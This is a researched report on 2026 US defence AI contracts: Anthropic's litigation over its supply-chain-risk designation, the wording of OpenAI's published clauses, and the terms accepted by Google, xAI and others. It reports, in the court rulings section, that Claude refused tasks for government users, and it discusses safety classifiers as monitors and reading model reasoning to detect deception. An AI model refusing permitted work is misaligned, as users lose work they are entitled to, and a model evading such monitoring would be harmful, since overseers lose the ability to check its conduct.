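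The formal designation, dated 3 March, was made under two laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code lets the defence secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems because "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology. Challenges under the 2018 Act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed there on the same day it sued in San Francisco. It did not receive the full written determination under that Act until 19 March, ten days after suing.

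The courts then ruled in this order:

- **26 March:** Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's directive and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. She left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed a week later, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.
- **8 April:** The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. The case raised "novel and difficult questions", according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. But the judges saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a litigation database's entry on the case. They would not take over decisions about how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active conflict.
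- **27 August:** Judge Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims. A court gives summary judgment without a trial when the important facts are not in real dispute.
- **25 September:** A D.C. Circuit panel upheld the exclusion under the 2018 Act by two votes to one.
- **13 October:** Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still undecided on 20 November.

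The August order shows more about what the Pentagon knew. Judge Lin called the administrative record "slim". The government's whole reasoning was in Michael's memo of 2 March, written after Trump's order and Hegseth's directive. The record contained no earlier document in which the Pentagon identified Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, even though the company had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

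The Pentagon also changed its explanation during the case. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. By 24 March he was discussing only the risk from updated models, and the government later conceded that it had no evidence for the original claim. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." Judge Lin found it hard to reconcile that email with Michael's description of Anthropic as hostile.

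The judge ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech, denied it due process and misused section 3252. The government won on a separate claim about the limits of presidential power and on some claims against agencies that had taken no final action or had not taken part.

The D.C. Circuit majority saw the facts very differently in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing military operation overseas, which left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed. In the majority's view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for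 publicly supporting AI regulation.

The California record makes both incidents look less serious. The refusals that the government repeatedly cited in that case occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using commercial Claude rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the dispute over the operation, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude when talking with a software supplier, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

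The courts may have split partly because the statutes differ. Judge Lin could ask whether Anthropic was an "adversary" planning something covert, while the 2018 Act refers to "any person". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the D.C. Circuit relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, when Congress's own words describe other kinds of threat. Anthropic warns in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

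If the panel's decision stands, a company that insists on a usage restriction risks losing all of its Pentagon work, including subcontracts, not just the contract under negotiation. Fewer companies would then be likely to insist, so the public would see fewer disputes like this one.

### Claude on classified networks since March

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days, which would have meant by 1 September. The injunction covered only one of the two designations, so the other remained in force while the Pentagon moved to new suppliers.

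The move took slightly longer than planned. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Claude and the rest would follow by the end of the month, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). All the work on Palantir's Maven system had moved "months ago". Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, though he had an obvious interest in describing the change as a success.

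Some agencies seem to have kept working with Anthropic. Judge Lin cited news reports from around April that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Her order does not describe the terms of that use. It is also unclear what happened to the company's earlier contracts. Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled them, but the government argued in California that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

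### What the filings established about the contract

The undisputed facts in the August order are strong evidence because the government had access to its own agreements and a strong reason to correct any false account of them. Other claims are supported only by one side's statements.

| Claim | Support in the filings |
|---|---|
| The military usage policy always barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans | Undisputed in California, and the D.C. Circuit also treated the bans as existing contract terms |
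| The Pentagon itself had agreed to those bans | Anthropic alleged this, but the California findings mention agreement only by the Pentagon's platform partners |
| Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts or change a deployed model | Sworn evidence that the government did not rebut |
| Anthropic wanted an approval role in military operations | Michael's account of one meeting, about exceptions to the bans; Judge Lin found no evidence of any wider demand |
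| Anthropic objected to a particular operation | One executive asked about it, for reasons the record does not explain |
| Anthropic might sabotage a future model | A prediction by the Pentagon, with no evidence of an attempt or a plan |

Even the best-established terms are known only in paraphrase. Judge Lin based her description of the usage policy on the executives' declarations and quoted no clause from a signed contract. The documents also differ in wording that could matter. The complaint refers to lethal autonomous warfare "without human oversight", but the order's description of the policy omits that qualification. A reader cannot tell, for example, whether an officer's advance approval of a list of targets would count as human oversight.

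Court secrecy does not seem to be the main reason for these gaps. The government filed the entire administrative record on the public docket, as the Northern District of California noted, and Clearinghouse's list of filings in the D.C. Circuit case, which runs to late August, marks none as sealed. The missing terms seem to be in documents that neither side needed to file. The August order and the complaint's description of the contracts leave out:

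- the exact text of the two bans, with any definitions
- the kinds of intelligence collection that the military policy allowed
- what Anthropic could do if it learned of a breach
- the contract between Anthropic and the Pentagon's main contractor, including its price
- who owned the data and any models fine-tuned on it

Parts of Anthropic's July 2025 agreement came out separately through FOIA. The best remaining lead on the two bans in the court papers is the correspondence between Amodei and Michael, which fills roughly the first 46 pages of the administrative record. Their draft clauses could show how each side wanted to define the disputed uses, although a draft does not prove what an earlier contract said. A breach-of-contract suit would probably have put the signed clauses before a judge. But Anthropic sued over retaliation and the misuse of security laws, so the courts could decide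 its claims without settling exactly what the bans covered.

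## How much of its Pentagon agreement has OpenAI published?

OpenAI has published eight sentences, about 260 words, of the agreement that put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It published six on 28 February 2026, the day after the deal, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and added two on 2 March. No other frontier developer appears to have volunteered as much wording from a government contract. Even in Anthropic's lawsuits, the bans at the centre of the dispute are known mainly from paraphrase.

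Alongside the sentences it quotes from the contract, OpenAI describes other terms in its own words and makes promises about how it will run the system. The description includes three "red lines" that rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The contract wording on weapons and automated decisions is narrower than these red lines, which readers could easily mistake for contract terms.

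| Subject | OpenAI's description or promise | Contract wording it has quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No use to direct them | No use to direct them independently where law or policy requires human control |
| High-stakes decisions | No automated ones | None that already need a human's approval |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" and, since March, no intentional surveillance |
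| Intelligence agencies | Excluded without a new agreement | None |
| Later changes in the law | Today's standards continue to apply | One directive cited by date |
| Safety stack | OpenAI has full discretion over it | None |
| Deployment | Cloud only | None |
| Cleared OpenAI staff | They will be "in the loop" | None |
| Termination | OpenAI may end the contract if the government breaks it | None |

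### The February wording

The opening sentence lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", provided the use fits applicable law, the military's operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that none of these qualifications limits the Pentagon much. "Applicable law" repeats the word "lawful", operational requirements are the military's own needs, and the military could probably write the protocols itself. A State Department official also described the contract as permitting "all lawful use", according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed by The Atlantic About Pentagon’s Deal With OpenAI* (2026).

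That reading is mostly right, but OpenAI still gains something from a contract that repeats the law. The company generally could not sue the Pentagon for violating other people's Fourth Amendment rights, as Tillipman explained in Washington Technology, but it could treat the same conduct as a breach of its own agreement. In practice, the government would decide whether a use was lawful, and OpenAI could dispute that decision only afterwards.

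The sentence on weapons bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". There may be few such rules. *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on Astral Codex Ten written in consultation with a national security lawyer, identifies no statute specifically on autonomous weapons. That leaves Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The US government describes "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons and situations. Pentagon lawyers could also argue that judgment is not control, since a commander might use judgment in approving a system beforehand and then control none of its strikes.

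The same sentence covers other "high-stakes decisions", but only those for which the same rules already require human approval. If those rules don't require an official to approve a citizen's "social credit" score, the clause does not forbid automating the score, although OpenAI's red line would.

According to another sentence, AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must go through rigorous testing before deployment under Directive 3000.09. Howard and Versweyveld think this describes existing policy and creates no new duty. The word "must" gives OpenAI some basis to disagree, but on either reading the Pentagon may deploy an autonomous weapon that passes its tests.

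For intelligence work, the Pentagon has to handle "private information" in line with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), its own directives and Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence activities. The government has run very large surveillance programmes under some of these authorities. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, cites a decade of bulk collection of Americans' phone records under FISA and dragnets that collected data on millions of people under the executive order.

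The contract also rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", so a programme with some constraint, such as an internal approval step, might be allowed. EFF, a digital rights group, asked what "unconstrained" means and who decides. In a statement reproduced by techyes, OpenAI interpreted the contract much more strictly, saying the Pentagon could not collect or analyse Americans' data "in a bulk, open-ended, or generalized way". Putting those words in the contract would have avoided much of the argument that followed.

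The last of the six sentences bans use for domestic law enforcement except as permitted by laws the armed forces must already obey, including the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military for civilian policing.

### Bought data and the March amendment

The February wording on surveillance covered only "private information", which left a gap for the location records, browsing histories and other personal data that US agencies buy from commercial brokers. The Pentagon could argue that data anyone can buy is not private, and it regards the purchases as lawful. After a 2021 investigation by Senator Ron Wyden's office, the Pentagon told him that the Defense Intelligence Agency's lawyers had approved buying Americans' location data without a warrant, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026).

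If buying the data is lawful, a contract for "all lawful purposes" lets the Pentagon run it through OpenAI's models. The Supreme Court limited warrantless access to some mobile-phone location records in 2018, but Laperruque notes that no independent court has ruled on the purchases. Until recently, the main obstacle was that no agency had enough staff to read millions of people's records. A language model could read them and, in an example from Astral Codex Ten, give every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score.

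When someone on X asked whether OpenAI's contract allowed the Pentagon to analyse commercially available data at scale, Katrina Mulligan, the company's head of national security partnerships, replied that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this". The Pentagon's letter to Wyden contradicts her. If OpenAI's negotiators shared her view when they accepted "all lawful purposes", they permitted more than they realized.

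The two sentences added on 2 March address this gap. Under the first, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. Under the second, the Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including through the "procurement or use of commercially acquired" personal information. Pentagon lawyers can no longer argue that data falls outside the restriction because a broker sold it. The word "use" also matters, because the government has long maintained that surveillance means collecting data, not searching data it already holds. The new wording is broader than OpenAI's red line in one respect, since it is not limited to "mass" surveillance.

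Critics then focused mostly on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". When an agency picks up Americans' data while looking for foreigners, the government calls the collection incidental. Laperruque cites US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If one per cent of those users were American, the military obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without intending to track any of them. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that the wording was a "get out of jail free card". In Lawfare, Tillipman warned that "intentionally" might "swallow the prohibition" unless the contract also defines domestic surveillance or controls what happens to incidental results.

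Other parts of the amendment are also loosely worded. The published text does not define "surveillance", "tracking" or "monitoring", and a lawyer could argue that tracking and monitoring require repeated observation, so a single query would not count as either. The sentence on bought data states the Pentagon's understanding of the ban, which is weaker than a plain prohibition. The opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", might merely introduce the ban or limit it to surveillance that is already illegal. Tillipman leans towards the second reading, because the published terms leave interpretation to the Pentagon.

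An analyst who searched purchased data for a named American would probably breach the March wording. Bulk analysis of a mixed dataset for a foreign intelligence purpose would probably not breach it, even if the analysis produced detailed information about many Americans.

The amendment is also good evidence that partial disclosure can lead to changes in a contract. Critics could see which words were missing from the February text, and the parties changed it within three days. Tillipman attributes the change to public backlash, including a user boycott and an open letter signed by hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees, rather than to formal legal review.

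On the same day, OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the company's services, but it did not quote this limit. OpenAI wrote that serving them would require "a new agreement". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that it would need "a follow-on modification" to the existing contract, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The difference could matter because amending a contract is usually much easier than negotiating a new one.

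Brad Carson, a former Army general counsel, told The Intercept that he did not believe the contract contained this limit. He is not a neutral critic, because he co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic. Laperruque calls the exclusion meaningful but asks whether an intelligence agency could get another Pentagon office to run its queries, or use the system through a joint task force. Poulson notes in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI's separate contract with Cyber Command was also active at the time. Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency, but Paul Nakasone, who is now on OpenAI's board, used to lead both it and the NSA.

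### The claim that the law is fixed at signing

The Pentagon can rewrite its own policies, so a contract that relies on them may offer little lasting protection. OpenAI says the agreement refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", and that the Pentagon must meet those standards even if the rules change. An X user asked whether "applicable law" meant the law at signing or the law when the Pentagon acts. Mulligan replied that "we intended it to mean" the law at signing.

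If the full contract supports this claim, it contains a substantial restriction. Even if the Pentagon relaxed Directive 3000.09 for everyone else, it would still have to meet the 2023 standard under its contract with OpenAI. Tillipman agreed in Washington Technology that such a term would go beyond restating current law.

The published sentences give the claim little support. Only Directive 3000.09 has a version date, 25 January 2023. The years after the National Security Act and FISA are part of their names, and Congress has since amended both laws. If the agreement referred to FISA as it stood in 1978, it would leave out the warrantless collection programme that Congress added in 2008, and neither party can have meant that. The other references, to "applicable law", "applicable DoD directives" and "Department policy", are undated.

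The dated reference also doesn't do what OpenAI needs, because it is in the sentence about testing rather than the ban on directing autonomous weapons. The ban refers to Pentagon policy in general, so it would appear to narrow if a later directive dropped the requirement for human judgment.

Tillipman thinks the date gives OpenAI limited support, since it suggests that the parties had a specific version of the directive in mind. Howard and Versweyveld think it gives none, because they read the sentence as only describing the directive. They add that courts ordinarily judge lawfulness as of the time a party performs a contract, citing two Supreme Court cases.

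In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), a railroad had settled a couple's injury claims in 1871 by giving them free passes for life. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the court ruled that the couple could no longer enforce the deal. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings banks had agreed to comply with applicable statutes and regulations in return for favourable accounting treatment, which Congress then abolished. According to Howard and Versweyveld, the court held that the compliance clause required the banks to obey new laws as they took effect. They also note that some international investment agreements contain explicit "freezing clauses", which would be unnecessary if an ordinary reference to the law already meant the law as it stood at signing.

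These are strong reasons to think that "all lawful purposes", on its own, refers to the law at the time of use, but weaker reasons to think that the Pentagon could not promise to follow an older, stricter standard. In *Mottley*, the new law prohibited what the contract required. By contrast, if Congress or the Pentagon relaxed a rule on weapons, the Pentagon could keep following the old rule without breaking any law. In *Winstar*, Congress was free to change the rules, but the court still held the government liable for breaking its promises to the banks.

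Howard and Versweyveld doubt that even an explicit freezing clause would bind the government, because a doctrine of federal contract law protects the government from liability for the effects of its general laws. That objection seems more relevant to a new Act of Congress than to a promise by the Pentagon about how it will use one product.

To support OpenAI's claim, the unpublished part of the contract would need at least:

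- wording that adopts each cited law and policy "as in effect on" a stated date, a phrase Tillipman suggests
- a statement that those versions are binding terms
- a rule that they override the general permission for "all lawful purposes" if the two conflict

According to Astral Codex Ten, the later clauses would not automatically override the opening permission, and the lawyer it consulted was very sceptical that the permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed. OpenAI may have wording that resolves these doubts, but the March update did not include it, even though it would have been the most persuasive text the company could publish.

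### OpenAI's control over the running system

OpenAI's promises about its own conduct could protect the public more than the clauses do. The company says it will provide its models only through the cloud and not on "edge" devices (hardware in the field, such as a drone). It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need edge deployment. Astral Codex Ten objects that a model in the cloud can steer a drone remotely, much as a human pilot does. The objection seems correct for any weapon with a reliable data link, but cloud-only deployment does rule out a weapon that has to keep choosing targets after losing its connection.

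The company also says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack and will not supply "guardrails off" models. It can run and update classifiers, which detect particular kinds of request, and use them to "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects the red lines. Anthropic had no comparable view of how Claude Gov was used. Tillipman (2026) suggests that OpenAI's control may restrict the Pentagon more than the explicit bans Anthropic wanted.

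Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) is a defence from inside the company. It reasonably argues that mass surveillance requires so many operations that a safety stack could prevent it even if it missed some of them. This is less reassuring about a few targeted searches or a single weapons decision. The post concedes that it is too soon to know whether the arrangement is sufficient, and that security clearances complicate the work. It adds that OpenAI plans to start with the least risky and most familiar uses.

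OpenAI has not published a clause on who prevails if its safety stack blocks a lawful request. In a January memo, Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads that as covering technical guardrails as well as contract terms. She also quotes Altman telling employees at a March staff meeting, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He hoped that having the best models would encourage the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". If having the best models is the company's real protection, that protection could weaken as soon as a competitor offers an equally good model with fewer restrictions.

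The promise to keep cleared staff "in the loop" is also vague. The Intercept observed that OpenAI had not explained how its experts could oversee a department with over two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilians. The readable part of the 27 February amendment provides for OpenAI engineers to help government employees set up and use the system. Any power to stop a particular use may be in the redacted "System Oversight" section.

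OpenAI adds that, "as with any contract", it could terminate the agreement if the government violated the terms. In March the company had not identified the type of contract, so Tillipman could not tell what termination rights it might have. The documents The Intercept obtained describe the deal as an amendment to the 2025 prototype agreement. OpenAI's right to terminate, including any notice period or chance for the Pentagon to correct a breach, therefore depends on the terms the two sides wrote into it.

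### Requests for the full text

Mulligan promised a "clear and more comprehensive explanation" of the relevant terms. None had been published by 3 March, when she wrote on X that she did not agree that she was "obligated to share contract language". A company spokesperson did not answer The Intercept's questions and sent links to Altman's earlier statements. OpenAI argued publicly that the contract, its technical controls, its staff and existing law would together protect the red lines, but that is not a reason to withhold the contract's wording.

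Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department national security lawyer, told The Intercept that OpenAI could clarify the matter only by releasing the contract. He thought the confusion might exist because OpenAI knew its limits were empty and wanted them for public relations, or because it understood the contract differently than the Pentagon did. Laperruque gave the company credit for the March disclosure but asked for more detail.

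OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing actual clauses from the agreement, since most of the criticism would have been impossible without them. But its competitors may have concluded that a company's contract wording attracts less scrutiny if the company publishes none of it.

On 26 July 2026, OpenAI's post still contained only the February and March text. In September, company spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the red lines were "also reflected in our signed agreement", but he listed them in OpenAI's broad terms and quoted no further clause. OpenAI also did not provide the full contract when questions arose about whether modification P00003 was a draft, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026).

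## What is known of the terms accepted by Google, xAI and other suppliers?

Apart from OpenAI, none of the companies the Pentagon lists as suppliers of AI to its classified networks appears to have published any wording from its agreement. Of these, Google's terms are the best known, because somebody described them to a reporter. Officials have confirmed that xAI signed an agreement, but little else about it. For most of the other suppliers, the only public information is the company's name on the list and a phrase about lawful use.

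### Google's deal of April 2026

Google signed at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April 2026, according to an unnamed person quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The next day The Information, a technology news site, reported the terms, citing one person familiar with the matter. The Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters summary with four main points:

- The Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose".
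- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.
- The parties agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance at home or autonomous weapons (choosing targets included) "without appropriate human oversight and control".
- Google gets no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions.

Reuters could not confirm this account, but other evidence supports parts of it. A Pentagon official confirmed the deal's existence to Bloomberg. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* cites a separate source who confirmed the "all lawful use" standard. GigaLaw's *Google Contract Allows Pentagon to Use AI Tools for 'Lawful' Purposes* summarizes a news report in which people with knowledge of the deal gave almost the same phrase, "any lawful governmental purpose". Only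 The Information's single source seems to support the duty to adjust filters and the lack of a veto, though Google disputed neither in the statements these outlets quoted.

It is unclear which contract Google amended. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* cites a company spokesperson who described an extension of a November agreement. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* describes an amendment to Google's $200 million contract, presumably the prototype award of July 2025. Anyone requesting the text under FOIA would be wise to ask for both.

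### "Should not" and "shall not"

In a contract, "shall not" normally creates a duty. If the Pentagon promised that it "shall not" use a model for mass surveillance and then did so, it would breach the contract, and the company could seek whatever remedy the agreement and the law allowed. "Should not" normally expresses a wish or an expectation, so ignoring it breaks no promise. The Federal Acquisition Regulation has long made a similar distinction, defining "shall" as the imperative and "should" as an expected course of action that officials follow unless it is inappropriate in the circumstances. The regulation does not govern other transaction agreements, but procurement lawyers on both sides would know the convention.

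Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, applied this reasoning to Google's deal. According to The Decoder, he thinks the phrase means that such uses would be unwelcome but would not breach the contract. A judge could still treat "should" as binding if the rest of the contract showed that the parties intended it to be, and Google could cite the opening words, "the parties agree". But the denial of any veto is evidence against that interpretation. Bullock is probably right, at least on the wording that has leaked.

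Changing one word would not have fixed the clause. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute at New York University, noted that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to be involved between the identification of a target and the order to fire. The grammar is also ambiguous. If "without appropriate human oversight and control" applies to both halves of the sentence, the parties do not object to mass surveillance of Americans when there is appropriate human oversight.

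Lawyers and academics who compared the deals mostly thought Google's was weaker than OpenAI's. Bullock told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that OpenAI's wording seemed to give some contractual guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance and that Google's did not. OpenAI's amended clause does use "shall not". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. Bullock cautioned that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine its assurances.

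### Google's filters and where the model runs

Google's duty to adjust safety settings may matter more than the sentence on surveillance and weapons. Bullock thinks this duty requires Google to remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack.

Military customers have good reason to want different filters, since a model that refuses to discuss weapons is of little use to people who plan operations. Anthropic also trained Claude Gov to refuse less, but it kept two bans and chose the changes itself. Under the reported terms, the government can ask Google to change its filters at any time. The leaked wording does not make clear whether Google may decline a request or whether anyone must record the changes.

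Google describes the arrangement more mildly. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that a spokesperson told Reuters the company was providing "API access to our commercial models, including on Google infrastructure", with industry-standard terms. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model. Ordinarily, the requests go to the developer's servers, where the developer can scan them for misuse.

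Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google's AI unit, DeepMind, over the deal, doubts that this happens on a classified network. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) guesses that Google installs servers inside the military's own isolated system, so that the Pentagon has an API but Google sees none of the traffic. Turner had no inside knowledge of the installation, but the guess fits what Google had already told customers. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* reports that in May 2025 Google's cloud division announced that customers could run Gemini at the Secret and Top Secret levels on its "air-gapped" equipment, meaning hardware cut off from outside networks.

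If Turner is right, Google, like Anthropic, could not check for mass surveillance. Turner also worries that nobody with the right training would read the model's written reasoning, which safety researchers use to look for deception. The Pentagon could assign its own staff to read it, but neither Google nor the Pentagon has disclosed whether the agreement requires this.

### What Google and its employees have said

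In Google's main public statement, spokesperson Jenn Crider said the company was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" supporting national security. She added that Google still shared a "consensus" that AI "should not be used" for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons, without appropriate human oversight. The statement closely follows the leaked clause, including the word "should". This makes the leak more credible, but the statement does not bind the Pentagon.

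On the day of the signing, more than 600 employees, many of them at DeepMind, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work. They argued that secrecy would prevent Google's representatives from knowing how the military used the technology. After the terms leaked, Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, called the limits "meaningless weasel words", according to Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*.

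Employees also objected to how little Google told them. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the deal, and that it was not explicitly mentioned in an internal memo on responsible AI and military partnerships. The researcher hoped staff could at least get the company to commit to more transparency. Turner learned of the signing late at night from a group chat.

Before the deal, Turner wrote a 25-page proposal for tougher terms. Under it, Google would have required human control over each use of force, with a neutral auditor checking compliance, and refused to let its models turn bulk data into profiles of people who were not already under investigation. If a customer insisted on "all lawful use", Google would have asked to read the legal memoranda explaining why the intended uses were lawful. By Turner's account, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis,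 referred the proposal to two senior policy staff, who never returned an assessment.

The Pentagon would probably have rejected most of this, since it had just broken with Anthropic over less. Google could also argue that its rivals had accepted similar language and that refusing carried serious legal and business risks, as Nolan reports. Those are fair reasons for signing, but they do not explain why Google said so little to its own staff.

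The dispute continued into the autumn. In May, DeepMind's British workers voted to unionize, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported that in June a Google director left over the Pentagon contracts. In October, Kirsch resigned, as did Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who had been on leave since the signing.

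Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable-use policies and AI principles, according to EconoTimes. Some evidence suggests that such reviews can have an effect. Turner quotes a Bloomberg report that Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone-swarm technology in February after an internal ethics review, though it officially cited a lack of resources. But Google knew what that technology was for, and a reviewer has no particular use to assess when a contract allows "any lawful government purpose".

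### xAI

xAI agreed to classified use before OpenAI or Google did. On 23 February 2026 a defence official confirmed that the company had signed an agreement covering its Grok model, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic was then resisting, and it did not respond to Axios' questions.

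No clause of xAI's agreement appears to be public, nor does its price, end date or any limit on use. xAI may have accepted the standard without exceptions, or it may have obtained exceptions it has never mentioned. The first seems more likely, because xAI would have had good reason to advertise any limits that spring.

Little more is known about the terms for unclassified work. OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). None of the three is known to have listed which guardrails it lifted or what replaced them.

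xAI's records are harder to follow because the supplier's name keeps changing. The Pentagon made its 2025 award to xAI but listed SpaceX in May 2026. When it added Grok to GenAI.mil on 31 August, the supplier was "Starshield AI" (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). A researcher who searches a contract database for only one of these names could easily miss records under the others.

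More may be released through FOIA. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the Pentagon to produce Google's and xAI's classified-network documents. The papers it already had for those two companies contained no "System Oversight" section like the redacted one in OpenAI's amendment, but this is weak evidence about the classified deals.

### The eight agreements of May 2026

On the morning of 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection (a startup that Nvidia backs), Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. It added Oracle a few hours later in a post on X.

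According to a Pentagon spokesperson cited in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), some of the companies were already on contract while others were still finalizing the details of their agreements. The Pentagon has not said which companies were in each group. The OpenAI and Google entries may refer to the deals those companies had signed in February and April.

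The Pentagon gave the companies' names, a general purpose and two network levels. Impact Level 6 covers secret data, and Impact Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. It left out:

- the form, dates and prices of the agreements, including whether it was paying some companies at all
- the models it would get, and when
- any limits on use, and who could change the safety settings
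- what company staff could see or audit
- who would own the data, and how either side could leave

The War Department release uses the phrase "lawful operational use", and Turner quotes Emil Michael of the Pentagon as saying that the companies were supporting the armed services "for all lawful use cases". Such wording doesn't rule out further restrictions, since OpenAI's contract permits "all lawful purposes" and then adds some. The other seven companies might have restrictions too, but the announcement doesn't show whether they do.

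Four of the eight (Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Oracle) run large cloud services and can host other developers' models, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's. Whether the limits in OpenAI's own contract apply to an analyst who uses its models through Microsoft depends on terms that neither company has published.

Michael also told CNBC that the group included open-source providers, which he called a new effort for the department. Customers who download an open-source model can run and modify it without the developer's help. For those suppliers, a promise about filters would therefore mean little, and any real limit would have to be in the licence.

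### Intelligence agencies

As of November 2026, no text of an agreement between a frontier developer and the CIA, the NSA or any other US intelligence agency appears to be public. Prices, limits and model-access terms are unknown. An agency may refuse to confirm a secret agreement, so the lack of public documents is weak evidence that no such agreements exist.

The NSA has reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos model, which suggests that the agency has at least one arrangement, direct or through an intermediary. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part in the government's voluntary testing programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). An agency could have access to a model for testing without having access for spying, or the reverse.

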